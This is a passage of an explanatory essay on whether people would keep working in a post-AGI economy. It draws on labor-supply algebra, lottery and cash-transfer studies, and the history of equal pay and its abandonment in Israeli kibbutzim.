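# What wage-equalizing communities and lottery winners reveal about work after automation

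## Why people work, and what each kind of study changes

Labor supply is the amount of work people choose to do for pay. Economists have long studied how it responds to wages, taxes and wealth, mostly in societies where nearly every adult of working age needs a wage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a system that can do nearly all the work people do at least as well as they can, could end that need. In a post-AGI economy, AI and robots can do nearly all production, and most people live largely on unearned income, which is money they receive whether or not they work, such as a prize, a dividend or a cash transfer. Would people in such an economy still produce anything?

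No society has tried this, but some people have lived with parts of it. Members of Israeli kibbutzim shared their income equally for most of a century, lottery winners and recipients of cash grants get money they did not earn, and volunteers work without pay. These cases remove different reasons for working, and a little algebra makes the differences clear.

The definition of AGI above is close to what *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls the economic family, which identifies AGI by its effect on the labor market and includes the definition in OpenAI's charter. The paper criticizes this family for mixing a claim about what machines can do with a claim about what is profitable to have them do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates the two by saying that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, though a person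 may remain cheaper for some tasks. So AGI could exist for some time before a post-AGI economy did.

### The choice between pay and free time

The standard model assumes that people give up free time to get money, and would work less if they could have the same money anyway. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) connects this idea with Adam Smith's phrase "toil and trouble". In the model, a person has T hours a week to divide between work and everything else. They earn a net (take-home) wage of w dollars an hour and receive N dollars a week in unearned income. If they work h hours, they have wh + N dollars to spend and T - h hours free.

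To get a prediction out of this, economists need a rule for how the person trades money against time. A common one adds two logarithms:

utility = 0.4 ln(wh + N) + 0.6 ln(T - h)

The logarithms represent diminishing returns, so an extra $100 matters less to someone who already spends $2,000 a week than to someone who spends $200. The weights show how much spending (0.4) and free time (0.6) matter to this invented person. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, used a version of this formula to study lottery players in Massachusetts. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, used a version with a minimum level of consumption and a retirement age to study lottery players in Sweden.

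The person adds hours of work until the last hour brings as much satisfaction through spending as it costs in lost free time:

0.4w / (wh + N) = 0.6 / (T - h)

Rearranging gives earnings:

wh = 0.4wT - 0.6N

Suppose T is 100, roughly the waking hours in a week, and the hourly wage w is $20. With no unearned income, the person works 40 hours and earns $800. If they then receive an unearned $250 a week, their earnings fall to $650, which is 32.5 hours of work, and their total spending rises to $900. They have in effect used $150 of the $250 to buy free time and $100 to buy everything else.

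That drop of 7.5 hours is an income effect, the change in work that comes from being richer when the reward for an extra hour stays the same. The marginal propensity to earn (MPE) measures this effect as the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Here it is -150/250, or -0.6, so each dollar received lowers earnings by 60 cents.

The example exaggerates the MPE, which the two lottery studies put nearer -0.1, because it treats all 100 waking hours as hours the person might work. The weights that make someone without unearned income work 40 percent of the available hours also make the MPE -0.6. Cesarini and colleagues estimated the number of available hours from their data and got about 1,870 a year, almost exactly full-time work in Sweden. Someone who already works most of the available hours has a large weight on spending and a small one on free time, and so a small MPE.

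A change in the wage is more complicated because it affects hours in two ways. Suppose the wage falls from $20 to $10 for someone with no unearned income. An hour off now costs $10 in lost pay instead of $20, so the person has less reason to work. Economists call this the substitution effect, the change in work that comes from a change in the reward for an extra hour. But the person is also poorer, which is a reason to work more, and this is the income effect. In the formula, the two effects cancel and hours stay at 40. To separate them, suppose the person also receives $400 a week, just enough to still have $800 by working 40 hours. Hours then fall to 16 because of the substitution effect. Without the $400, the income effect brings them back to 40.

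| Net wage | Unearned income per week | Hours worked | Earnings | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 40 | $800 | $800 |
| $20 | $250 | 32.5 | $650 | $900 |
| $10 | $0 | 40 | $400 | $400 |
| $10 | $400 | 16 | $160 | $560 |
| $2 | $0 | 40 | $80 | $80 |
| $2 | $250 | 0 | $0 | $250 |

The two effects cancel exactly only because of the logarithms, but something similar seems to happen in practice. According to Cesarini and colleagues, many labor economists agree that large, permanent changes in wages alter hours only modestly. They agree much less on whether both effects are small or both are large and offset each other. The answer hardly matters as long as wages and living standards rise together, but it matters a great deal if people become richer while the reward for an extra hour stays the same or falls. In that case, no increase in the reward offsets people's tendency to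 work less as they become richer.

The last two rows of the table are closest to automation. At a wage of $2 and with no other income, the person works 40 hours for $80 because they have to. With $250 of unearned income and the same wage, they do not work at all (the formula gives negative earnings, which means zero hours), and would not start until the wage passed $3.75. In the table, the person stops working only when the low wage and the unearned income are combined, since they still worked at $20 an hour when they had the $250.

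Stopping work altogether is a change on the extensive margin, meaning whether a person works at all. The earlier cut from 40 hours to 32.5 was a change on the intensive margin, meaning how many hours a working person works. Output may fall by a similar amount whether everyone works a fifth less or a fifth of people quit, but life in the two societies would be rather different.

### Work valued for itself

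In the model so far, nobody works for a wage of zero. Yet people do, and even paid jobs supply more than pay. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes a job as a bundle that holds income together with structure, social identity and purpose. The simplest way to put the rest of the bundle into the model is to add a term b·h, where b is what an hour of work is worth to the person apart from the money:

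utility = 0.4 ln(wh + N) + 0.6 ln(T - h) + b·h

If the wage is zero and the person lives on N, work no longer affects spending, so the person only compares b with the value of a free hour. When all T hours are free, the first hour given up is worth 0.6/T. The person therefore works at a zero wage if b exceeds 0.6/T, which is 0.006 when T is 100. Above that threshold, they work T - 0.6/b hours. With T still at 100, that is 25 hours if b is 0.008 and 40 if b is 0.01.

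For someone living on $250 a week, the threshold of 0.006 is worth $3.75 an hour, which is also the lowest wage that a person who gets nothing from work but money would accept. The threshold does not depend on unearned income. If b is above it, no amount of unearned income will make a person stop working, but if b is below it, a large enough unearned income always will, whatever the wage.

This makes small MPEs hard to interpret. A person with b = 0.01 and a wage of $20 works about 63 hours with no unearned income and about 61 with $250 a week, an MPE of roughly -0.17. That is close to the lottery estimates, but Cesarini and colleagues fit their Swedish data using a model with no b, only a limited supply of hours. The two models predict much the same behavior for people who earn ordinary wages. When the wage falls to zero, however, the person with b still works 40 hours a week, while the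 person without it stops working. We therefore can't determine from lottery studies alone which model better describes a typical worker.

Treating b as constant is also too simple. The fiftieth hour of a week is probably less enjoyable than the fifth, and what matters is how much more value a person gets from work than they could find elsewhere. Jacobs's model of whether to keep a job includes this comparison. It divides the non-monetary value of work into intrinsic meaning, community and status, and subtracts from each what the person would have outside the job. The payment needed to make someone quit is their salary plus a premium for the remainder. Free time can replace much of the company of colleagues, so the community part may be small. The status part can be negative if a guaranteed income would let the person leave for something more prestigious. In Jacobs's survey of four countries,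 a fifth of workers said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary to leave. This suggests a substantial premium for some people, but answers about a hypothetical offer are weak evidence of what people would do.

There is also no guarantee that b would survive the arrival of AGI. Part of the satisfaction of a job is that somebody needs it done, and Restrepo argues that jobs would lose this link to other people's needs once human skill no longer noticeably raised living standards. And b measures only what an hour of work is worth to the worker, which can be a lot even if the hour produces nothing that anyone else wants.

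### What each kind of study changes

The kibbutz removes nearly all of the financial reward for extra effort. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Ran Abramitzky and Victor Lavy treat its equal sharing as a 100 percent income tax, because even members with outside jobs handed in their salaries and everyone drew the same amount. The actual rate is slightly lower, since a member of a community of 100 keeps one hundredth of whatever they add. If all 100 had the preferences in the worked example and cared only about their own spending and free time, each would work about 40 minutes a week. Any work beyond that has to come from something the two-term formula leaves out, such as a b above zero, loyalty, or neighbors who notice who is missing from the fields.

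Lotteries and most cash transfers add unearned income without changing the wage, so they give the clearest evidence of the income effect. One exception is the set of negative income tax experiments that the United States ran in the 1970s. Imbens and colleagues point out that these combined a guaranteed income with a tax on families' earnings, so N and w changed together. The period measured also matters, because a sensible winner spreads a lump-sum prize over the rest of their life. Someone who wins $100,000 and then earns $1,000 less every year for eleven years has an MPE of -0.01 over a single year and -0.11 over the whole period.

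Volunteering is unpaid, so it comes closest to showing b on its own. But most volunteers live on other income, and they chose both to volunteer and which tasks to do. Their work is therefore poor evidence of what everyone else would do without pay, or of whether anyone would volunteer for unpleasant jobs such as cleaning drains.

Automation may both lower wages and raise unearned income, though neither is certain. In Restrepo's model of an AGI economy, wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Average wages need not fall below their old level if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but workers can take a sudden pay cut when a machine becomes able to do the last task that only they could do. In either case, labor's share of national income in the model goes to zero. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative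 AI* (2026) likewise describes wages gradually losing their central role as that share falls. Most of the income goes to the owners of computing power, and it becomes unearned income for everyone else only if governments tax and redistribute it or treat computing power as a public resource. Otherwise, people whose wages collapsed would be in the fifth row of the table, working 40 hours for $80.

### Separating cause from coincidence

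People with a lot of unearned income differ from people with none in other ways, so comparing how much the two groups work doesn't isolate the effect of the income. Someone may have a large investment portfolio because they like working, for example. Imbens and colleagues note that researchers often treated a spouse's earnings or income from property as unrelated to a person's own decisions about work, an assumption they call tenuous.

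Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the money. The people who miss out form a control group, and since only luck separates them from the recipients, their later behavior shows what the recipients would have done without the money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, give an unusually clear example. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups at random. One group got survey work, about three days a week for eight weeks, at $5.30 a week. Another got a weekly fee of $5.30 for answering questions, with no job. The control group answered the same kind of questions for $0.60. Comparing the job with the control group gives the effect of work and money together, and comparing it with the cash group isolates the work. (Of those with the job, Hussam and colleagues found, 66 percent would give up cash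 to go on working for a while unpaid.)

Lotteries also randomize, but only among people with the same chance of winning, and people who buy more tickets win more often. Cesarini and colleagues therefore sort players into groups they call cells. In one Swedish subscription lottery, for example, they match each big winner with up to 100 non-winners who held the same number of tickets in the same month. When they ignored the cells and used only changes in each player's own prizes and earnings over time, the estimated effect was about 50 percent larger.

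Often nothing was randomized, so researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by some event with the change in a group not affected, or not yet affected. Imbens and colleagues calculate one by hand. Between the six years before the lottery and the six years after, winners' average annual earnings fell by $1,877, while those of players who had won only small prizes rose by $448. Winners' earnings therefore fell by $2,325 relative to the other players'. Dividing that drop by the additional prize money winners received, about $55,000 a year, gives an MPE of -0.042.

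This method depends on the assumption that, without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this parallel trends, and *Difference-in-Differences Methodology* (2019) explains it by comparing New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose, with Pennsylvania, where it did not. The assumption is doubtful in the hand calculation because the comparison players were on average six years older than the winners and had more schooling. That is one reason Imbens and colleagues go on to make more careful estimates, which are larger.

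Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) write in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that the difference-in-differences method is well understood for two groups and two periods, but warn that practice can be ad hoc in more complex cases. Kibbutzim are one such case because they gave up equal pay in different years from 1998 on, and a careless calculation can end up using communities that have already changed as the benchmark for those changing now. Abramitzky and Lavy avoid this in their study of schooling by comparing high-school students in kibbutzim that reformed between 1998 and 2000 with students in kibbutzim that waited until 2003 or 2004, before and after the early reforms. They also check that the two groups of students had similar backgrounds and earlier results. The late reformers are a better control group than Israel at large would be. But the kibbutzim chose when to reform, many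 of them under heavy debt, and if the most indebted went first, some of the apparent effect of pay may be due to near-bankruptcy.

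## Work under equal pay in the kibbutz

A kibbutz is a community in Israel whose members own its property in common and, in the traditional form, share its income equally. About a dozen young Jewish immigrants from Russia and Eastern Europe founded the first one, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. They began as farms and added factories when Israel industrialized in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1995, 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim, about 2.6 percent of the country's Jewish population. Nearly all kibbutzim kept equal sharing until the late 1990s, so for decades their members earned no more for doing more, harder or more skilled work.

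Members of a traditional kibbutz handled almost no money. They got food, medical care, child-rearing and education free, and at first the kibbutz also allocated most other goods directly (Abramitzky 2007, *The Limits of Equality*). By the end of the 1920s, members could choose what they wanted within categories such as clothing. They ate in a communal dining hall. Their children lived together in separate houses with a caregiver, and might see their parents for only a couple of hours a day, until families began taking them home in the 1970s.

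Kibbutz bylaws required members to contribute their "full working power" and let the kibbutz choose their job, as Abramitzky (2005) notes in an earlier draft of *The Limits of Equality*. A work organizer assigned the jobs. Abramitzky says in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 78*) that there was no unemployment, because the organizer could always send someone to peel potatoes in the kitchen. But members could leave whenever they liked, and Israeli cities were never far away. Observers generally thought kibbutz living standards were higher than in the rest of the country, although nobody measured this rigorously, as Abramitzky (2004) points out in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*.

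### The arithmetic of free riding

Free riding means taking a share of what a group produces while contributing less than one could. In a kibbutz of 440 members, the average size, a member who produces an extra $100 receives 1/440 of it, or about 23 cents. A member who skips ten hours of work worth $20 an hour costs the community $200 but loses only about 45 cents of income.

Abramitzky gives a general proof, which is a special case of a theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström. Let X be the group's total output, a the effort of one member, and v the cost of that effort to the member in tiredness and lost free time. The group does best if the member keeps adding effort until

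dX/da = dv/da

At that point, the last bit of effort adds exactly as much output as it costs. But a selfish member of a group of N people receives only 1/N of the output, and therefore stops when

(1/N) · dX/da = dv/da

Each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, so the selfish member stops sooner. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up worse off than if they had all worked harder. The table shows the same reasoning for the person in the earlier example, who produces $20 an hour.

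| Members sharing equally | Member's share of an extra $100 | Weekly work per member | Weekly income per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 40 hours | $800 |
| 2 | $50 | 25 hours | $500 |
| 10 | $10 | 6 hours 15 minutes | $125 |
| 100 | $1 | 40 minutes | $13 |
| 440 | $0.23 | 9 minutes | $3 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | 4 minutes | $1 |

Kibbutz members worked more than nine minutes a week. The table also suggests that keeping a kibbutz small could do little to preserve the financial incentive to work, since even ten people sharing equally would lose most of it. If small size encouraged work, it must have done so in some other way.

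### Equal sharing as insurance

The usual explanation for why people accepted equal sharing is that the founders were socialists. Abramitzky adds a more self-interested reason, that equal sharing works as insurance. The founders were young, had just arrived in a poor and uncertain country, and did not know which of them would turn out to be healthy or productive. In the early days, malaria could keep as much as half of a kibbutz's workforce idle on a given day, but members who fell ill still received an equal share.

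Abramitzky's grandmother benefited from this security. According to Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012), she left Poland in the 1930s for Kibbutz Negba and was left with two children when her husband died while serving in the Israeli army. She worked as a seamstress, and the kibbutz gave her round-the-clock nursing at the end of her life. Other members valued economic security too. Abramitzky reports that in a survey of over a thousand members in the late 1960s, three aims related to it together ranked second to establishing a just society.

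Insurance cannot fully explain equal pay. Kobi Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, observes that a community can provide substantial insurance without full equality. A kibbutz could have guaranteed every member a decent minimum and still paid the best workers more. Ideology is probably part of the reason kibbutzim chose full equality.

This kind of insurance also becomes harder to maintain once people learn how productive they are. Members who could earn more elsewhere have a reason to leave, people who earn little elsewhere have a reason to apply, and everyone has a reason to shirk. Abramitzky treats these as constraints on how equal a community can be and interprets many of the kibbutz's customs as ways of loosening them, though he does not claim that the founders designed the customs for this purpose.

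### Keeping productive members

The main deterrent to leaving was forfeiting one's share of the common property. In Abramitzky's model, people who are initially identical pool all their property and agree on how to divide future income. Each then learns whether they are a high or low earner and decides whether to stay.

Suppose half of a kibbutz's members could earn $120 a day outside and half could earn $60, so an equal share is $90. A high earner would gain $30 a day in income by leaving. If the use of the common property is worth at least $30 a day to each member, high earners stay and the kibbutz can keep full equality. If it is worth only $20, they leave unless the kibbutz pays them at least $100, which leaves at most $80 for each low earner. Wealthier kibbutzim can therefore afford more equality. Consistent with this, after a debt crisis in the 1980s made some kibbutzim much poorer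 than others, the poorer ones were more likely to give up equal pay.

Members who left a kibbutz gave up a lot. "You can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house," Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine. They also lost their share of the factory and the use of the swimming pool. People who had grown up in a kibbutz had never contributed any property, but they too left with little, because their parents had no savings to give them. The kibbutz also influenced which skills leavers took with them. For many years it did not let members go to college. By the 1970s they could study subjects that the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been more useful in Tel Aviv.

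To see who left anyway, Abramitzky used the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. Each time, a random fifth of households received a long questionnaire, so about 4 percent of the population answered it in both years, and their records can be linked. The sample included 1,577 Jewish adults who were aged 21 to 54 and living in a kibbutz in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them (22 percent) had left, or roughly 2 percent a year. People with more education and those in more skilled occupations left more often.

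The difference between skilled and unskilled people was larger among those leaving kibbutzim than among those leaving other rural places, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect the tendency of educated people everywhere to leave the countryside for cities. Abramitzky (2009) also finds in *The effect of redistribution on migration* that people who left kibbutzim went on to earn more than city natives who appeared similar in the data, which suggests that they had abilities or motivation that their education and occupation did not reveal.

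Earlier Israeli studies had found no such difference. Abramitzky describes one that followed a high-school class for seven years and found that leavers and stayers had scored equally well on a talent test. Another used former teachers' assessments, and in a third, members under 35 rated their own talent. These studies mostly covered young people, many of whom had not yet learned how much they could earn. In the insurance model, people leave because of that discovery, so the census evidence is a better test.

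However, it covers an unusual period, 1983 to 1995, when kibbutzim went through the debt crisis and a technology boom raised the salaries that skilled people could earn in the cities. Braude warns against generalizing from these years to the whole history of the kibbutz. Most members stayed even then, and the overall rate of leaving was lower than in other rural areas. This may be because members who left forfeited their property, but many may simply have liked living there.

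### Choosing who could join

Equal treatment was easy among the founding members because they were alike. Most were young and unattached, and many had trained together in youth movements. People who applied later as individuals had a better idea of their own prospects, and a kibbutz had more reason to worry about why they wanted to come. Applicants lived on the kibbutz for a trial period of a year or two before members voted on accepting them. From the mid-1980s, a central organization also screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill.

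In the linked censuses, only 90 of the 16,789 people with recorded earnings who lived outside kibbutzim in 1983 had joined one by 1995. Before joining, they had earned about 20 percent less on average than those who did not join (25,877 old shekels against 32,120). People with little education were no more likely to join than others, probably because the screeners could check an applicant's schooling, but past earnings were harder to verify. According to *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, the earnings gap was especially large among educated people, whose schooling would most easily have satisfied the screeners.

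This is consistent with Abramitzky's prediction that equal pay attracts people who have less to contribute. But 90 people is a small group, and low earnings do not necessarily indicate low ability or laziness. Someone who cares little about money might take a poorly paid job they enjoy, find communal life attractive, and be a very good kibbutz member. On the other hand, the kibbutzim chose whom to admit, so the applicants they rejected may well have earned even less. Abramitzky told The Jim Rutt Show that some kibbutzim tried admitting people more freely in the early 1980s and were unhappy with the results.

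Abramitzky also said that kibbutz members never made up more than about 7 percent of Israel's population. That figure is a rough indication of how many people will choose to live this way when they are free not to. It leaves out any applicants the kibbutzim rejected and includes any members who stayed because leaving was hard. The evidence on work in kibbutzim comes from a small group of people who had chosen kibbutz life or grown up in it.

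### Neighbors as supervisors

Screening and forfeited property don't give a member who intends to stay any reason to work hard. Kibbutzim rarely expelled or fined people who shirked. Expelling one person could mean losing a whole family, and if members feared expulsion, the kibbutz would no longer provide much insurance. The work organizer could give a shirker less desirable jobs, but most of the pressure to work came from other members.

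Much of the work was easy to observe. Anyone picking oranges could count how many bags the next person had filled. People who worked together also lived near each other, ate together and sent their children to the same school, so they quickly learned who was not doing their share. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody said anything to one shirker, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was such that he left the next morning.

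Members also rewarded effort with status. They rotated leadership positions such as secretary, treasurer and farm manager among the people they thought contributed most. These positions paid no more than other work but brought prestige and some power.

Abramitzky found no sign that smaller kibbutzim were better at maintaining equal pay than larger ones. Small size could still help, because disapproval is much harder to bear from people one sees at every meal than from strangers. Most kibbutzim had between 200 and 600 members, so perhaps they were all small enough for gossip to work, but there are no kibbutzim with, say, 50,000 members to compare them with.

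This supervision left members with less privacy. Abramitzky says that his mother, decades after leaving the kibbutz, still refuses to tell people where she is going.

### Did members work less?

In each of the censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995, when kibbutzim still had equal pay, kibbutz members reported longer average weekly hours than Jewish Israelis in either cities or other rural areas. These averages cover people aged 25 to 64 who worked at all. If free riding were as serious as the arithmetic implies, kibbutz members should have worked shorter hours than other people.

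One reason to be cautious about this result is that the hours are people's own estimates. A census question in the World Bank's archive asks how many hours a week a person generally worked, and members of a community that admired hard work may have rounded up. Another reason is that the averages come from broad categories, so anyone who worked 15 to 34 hours was counted as working 24.5.

A more serious problem is what counts as work. Interviewers' instructions for an Israeli census, also held by the World Bank, define work as an activity done for salary, profit or any other return. World Bank records show that one form lists kibbutz members separately from wage earners, so they could count as working without a wage. A kibbutz member who cooks in the communal kitchen is therefore probably working, while a woman in Tel Aviv who cooks dinner for her family is not. The same applies to laundry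 and childcare.

An article in *Interrogations* (1976) reports that almost all kibbutz women worked in the kitchen, laundry, ironing or childcare. Suppose a woman in the city has a 30-hour job and does 25 hours of housework, while a kibbutz woman spends 45 hours in the communal kitchen and does 10 hours of housework at home. Both work 55 hours, but the census records 30 for the city woman and 45 for the kibbutz woman. *Gender and health on the kibbutz* notes that women were still responsible for the housework that remained at home despite collective services.

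Another type of Israeli cooperative, whose members farmed together but kept separate households, credited married women's household tasks toward the eight hours a day that everyone owed. The census made no such adjustment. Comparing men alone would be more reliable, because fewer kibbutz men worked in these services, but the averages combine men and women.

The comparison excludes people with no work, who were rare in kibbutzim and more common elsewhere. This understates how much kibbutz members worked relative to other Israelis, because including people with no work would lower the averages more outside the kibbutz than inside. It is fairly safe to conclude that equal pay did not lead to short working weeks. There is much weaker evidence that members worked more than other Israelis once unpaid work is included.

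The hours members worked are weak evidence of what they would have chosen, because an organizer assigned the work and everyone could see who turned up. Neighbors could more easily notice that someone was absent from the cowshed than judge how much care that person took with the cows, so if equal pay reduced effort, it would be more likely to lower the quality of work than the hours.

Some evidence suggests that equal pay weakened the work ethic. In surveys in 2003 and 2005, researchers asked kibbutz members to rate the work ethic in their own kibbutz on a scale from 1 to 4. By then many kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay, so the researchers could compare them with those that had not. Members of the more equal kibbutzim reported a weaker work ethic, but also a better social atmosphere and better cultural activities. Wealth does not explain the weaker work ethic, because richer kibbutzim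 tended to have both more equality and higher ratings for work ethic. The more equal kibbutzim also had a weaker work ethic when compared with others of similar wealth.

These ratings are only opinions, and members may have used different standards. Someone who had just voted for unequal pay may have wanted to believe it was working. The rated work ethic also did not fall steadily with each step toward full equality. Abramitzky reports that earlier case studies found kibbutz members were more motivated at work than other Israelis. The two findings could both be true if kibbutzim attracted and raised people who took work seriously, but equal pay made them somewhat less diligent than they would otherwise have been.

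Members could also free ride by using too much of what was free. Braude mentions Abramitzky's example of overusing the communal laundry. Having children may be another, since the whole kibbutz shared the cost of raising them. Kibbutz women aged 30 to 44 had more children on average than women in cities, but they may equally have done so because communal childcare made having children easier, or because people who wanted large families liked kibbutz life.

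Education fits the theory less well. A high-school dropout and an engineer in the same kibbutz had the same standard of living, so members had no financial reason to study. Yet kibbutz members, most of whom were Ashkenazi Jews (those of European descent), had at least as much schooling on average as Ashkenazi Jews elsewhere in Israel. Almost all finished high school, though somewhat fewer had university degrees, which is not surprising given the restrictions on college. Some may have studied because they were curious or wanted the option of leaving. Abramitzky and Lavy suggest in their Cato Institute brief that others may have felt they owed it to the community.

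### Ideology and outside support

A sense of obligation to other members can greatly reduce the incentive to free-ride, even among people who are not selfless. Suppose a member values a dollar received by another member half as much as a dollar of their own. Producing an extra $100 is then worth about $50 to them, rather than 23 cents. This is comparable to facing a 50 percent tax, and plenty of people work under such taxes.

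Many of the founders came close to it anyway. They had prepared for communal life before they arrived, and they believed they were building both a just society and a Jewish state. Abramitzky said on The Jim Rutt Show that his grandmother did not miss a day's work in 55 years. The founders tried to pass these values on by raising children together and teaching them to put the group first. But researchers found that each generation was less ideological than the one before. People who had grown up in a kibbutz had not chosen it as their parents had.

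It is hard to say how much this mattered, because nobody has a good measure of each member's beliefs. Abramitzky instead compares kibbutzim from different political movements, one of which, Kibbutz Artzi, was more strongly socialist than the others. In his 2005 draft, he concluded that ideology had no apparent effect on whether a kibbutz kept equal pay. In the 2007 version, he found that more ideological kibbutzim kept more equality, but that wealth explained more of the differences between kibbutzim. Wealth also helped predict how many members left, while ideology did not. These results show whether equal pay survived, and bear only indirectly on how hard people worked under it.

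The census hours are a little more informative about effort. In 1995, members still reported longer hours than other Israelis, even though the founders' children and grandchildren had taken over. Hours should have fallen by then if only the founders' convictions had kept people working, so habit, assigned work and social pressure probably did much to keep them working. But Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) report that by the 1990s, before equal pay ended, members had begun to complain about shirkers.

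Kibbutzim also had outside support, from Jewish agencies before Israel existed and from its governments afterwards. Abramitzky lists land, subsidized water, tax advantages and an understanding that they could get credit if things went wrong. In return, kibbutzim settled the land, took in immigrants and helped with defense. The historian Henry Near thought that without this support, they might have remained a handful of eccentric communities.

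Outside subsidies paid for part of the kibbutzim's high living standards, so those standards are poor evidence that equal pay was efficient. The subsidies do not explain the long hours, because in the standard model people work less when they receive income that doesn't depend on how much they work. But the subsidies could have persuaded productive members to stay by making membership worth more.

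This support weakened after 1977, when the right-wing Likud party won power and the new government stopped treating kibbutzim as special. They still prospered for a few years, largely because high inflation made borrowing cheap. In 1985, the government brought inflation under control, but interest rates stayed high. The kibbutz movements now owed more than five billion dollars, Abramitzky writes, and many kibbutzim had to cut what they provided to members. Productive people then had less to lose by leaving, just as salaries in the cities were rising.

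## What happened when kibbutzim introduced unequal pay

Kibbutzim first responded to the crisis with small changes. During the 1990s, many began charging members for electricity, laundry and dining hall meals, and raised everyone's allowance in return. This gave members a reason to waste less but no reason to earn more. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim let members' incomes depend on their work.

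### Why members voted for it

Debt was the most urgent reason. Kibbutzim had taken cheap loans when inflation ran as high as 400 percent a year, and had used them to expand factories, improve swimming pools and enlarge homes so that children could live with their parents. Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev add in *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment* that the price of cotton fell and that kibbutzim lost money when the shares of Israel's major banks crashed. Creditors rescheduled or canceled some of the debt, but living conditions worsened in many kibbutzim, which could no longer count on much help from the state.

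The high-tech boom of the mid-1990s then gave skilled members another reason to leave, just as belief in equal pay was fading. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) quotes a member who called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". It also reports surveys from 2001 onward that asked members how much they supported Marx's principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". Even members of kibbutzim that had not yet changed their pay were lukewarm, rating their support at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

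Ending equal pay required at least 75 percent of the votes at a general meeting. The debate usually took about two years, and many kibbutzim voted more than once before reaching the threshold. Some opponents went to court. A state official, the Registrar of Cooperative Societies, also had to approve the new rules and made sure they protected weaker members. So the safety nets that followed were partly a legal requirement, although most members wanted them anyway.

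### How the new pay worked

Members with jobs outside the kibbutz, about a quarter of the total, now kept most of their salaries. Those who worked inside received roughly what an outsider with the same occupation, education, skills and experience would earn. The kibbutz taxed these wages to support older members and guarantee a minimum income to people with very low earnings. *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) reports that the tax on additional earnings fell from 100 percent to between 20 and 50 percent, depending on income. In a kibbutz of 440 people, a member's gain from an extra hour of work worth $20 rose from about 5 cents to between $10 and $16.

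Some kibbutzim adopted this "safety net" model in full. Others began with a "combined" model that had higher taxes and a wider safety net. In both, members still owned the land and factories together. They also had more expenses. Shlomo Getz, who directed the kibbutz research institute at the University of Haifa, said in The CJN's *Wage differentials common in kibbutzim* that members on salaries pay for services such as food, electricity, education and transportation.

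The model from the earlier sections predicts that members would work much longer hours after the reform. If everyone has the preferences in the worked example and the kibbutz spends its tax revenue equally on all members, replacing equal sharing with a 50 percent tax would lengthen the working week from 9 minutes to 25 hours, and a 20 percent tax would lengthen it to about 35 hours. Hours can't have risen this much, because members already reported full working weeks before the reform. If unequal pay made them more productive, it must have done so mainly in other ways, such as by encouraging them to take more care, find better jobs or study something more useful.

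### Which kibbutzim kept equal pay

Market-based wages spread quickly. Of 232 kibbutzim whose votes Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues could track, 3 had introduced them by the 1996 election, 124 by 2003 and 188 by 2013. By 2004, only about 15 percent of all kibbutzim still had full equal sharing. Some others had not yet adopted market-based wages but had already made smaller departures from equality.

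Kibbutzim in the more socialist Artzi movement were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing than those in the larger, more pragmatic Takam movement. But wealth mattered more than ideology, and richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal pay.

Wealthy kibbutzim may have kept equal pay partly because their members had more common property to lose by leaving and less reason to try anything new. Part of the link may also come from diligent members and competent managers, who would make a kibbutz more likely both to avoid ruinous debts and to find equal pay tolerable. The findings show that equality and prosperity can go together, but not that people become content with equal shares once they are rich enough. The wealth belonged to the community, and wealth that people could take with them would not have given productive members the same reason to stay.

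Perhaps kibbutzim adopted the reform because of bad loans rather than because equal pay had failed. They had shared equally for decades and stopped only after a financial crisis, which also bankrupted many Israeli businesses that paid people in the ordinary way. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues accept that some members probably voted for the reform because their kibbutz was nearly bankrupt, even though they still believed in socialism.

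The crisis clearly mattered, since a kibbutz's wealth predicts well whether it changed. But debt alone doesn't explain unequal pay, because kibbutzim could have cut everyone's living standards equally. The founders had been poor and still shared equally. By the 1990s, however, productive members could earn much more elsewhere, and many people thought their neighbors were shirking. Unequal pay was a response to these problems. Equal pay had created them or made them worse, and kibbutzim could tolerate them more easily while they were prosperous. Equal pay was probably already under strain, and the crisis determined when equal sharing ended and in which kibbutzim.

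To test the earlier worry that the most indebted kibbutzim reformed first, Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev also checked whether a kibbutz's economic strength in 1995 predicted when it reformed. They found no clear relationship, though they had the necessary data for only 44 kibbutzim and could have missed a moderate one. They attribute the timing mainly to factors such as members' ages, the leaders' skill and how long it took to reach a consensus.

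### Effects on schooling

The reform gave members a financial reason to study. Each year of schooling now raised their earnings by about 8 percent, as in the rest of Israel. Members who left the kibbutz could already profit from an education, so the incentive to study grew by a little less than this figure suggests.

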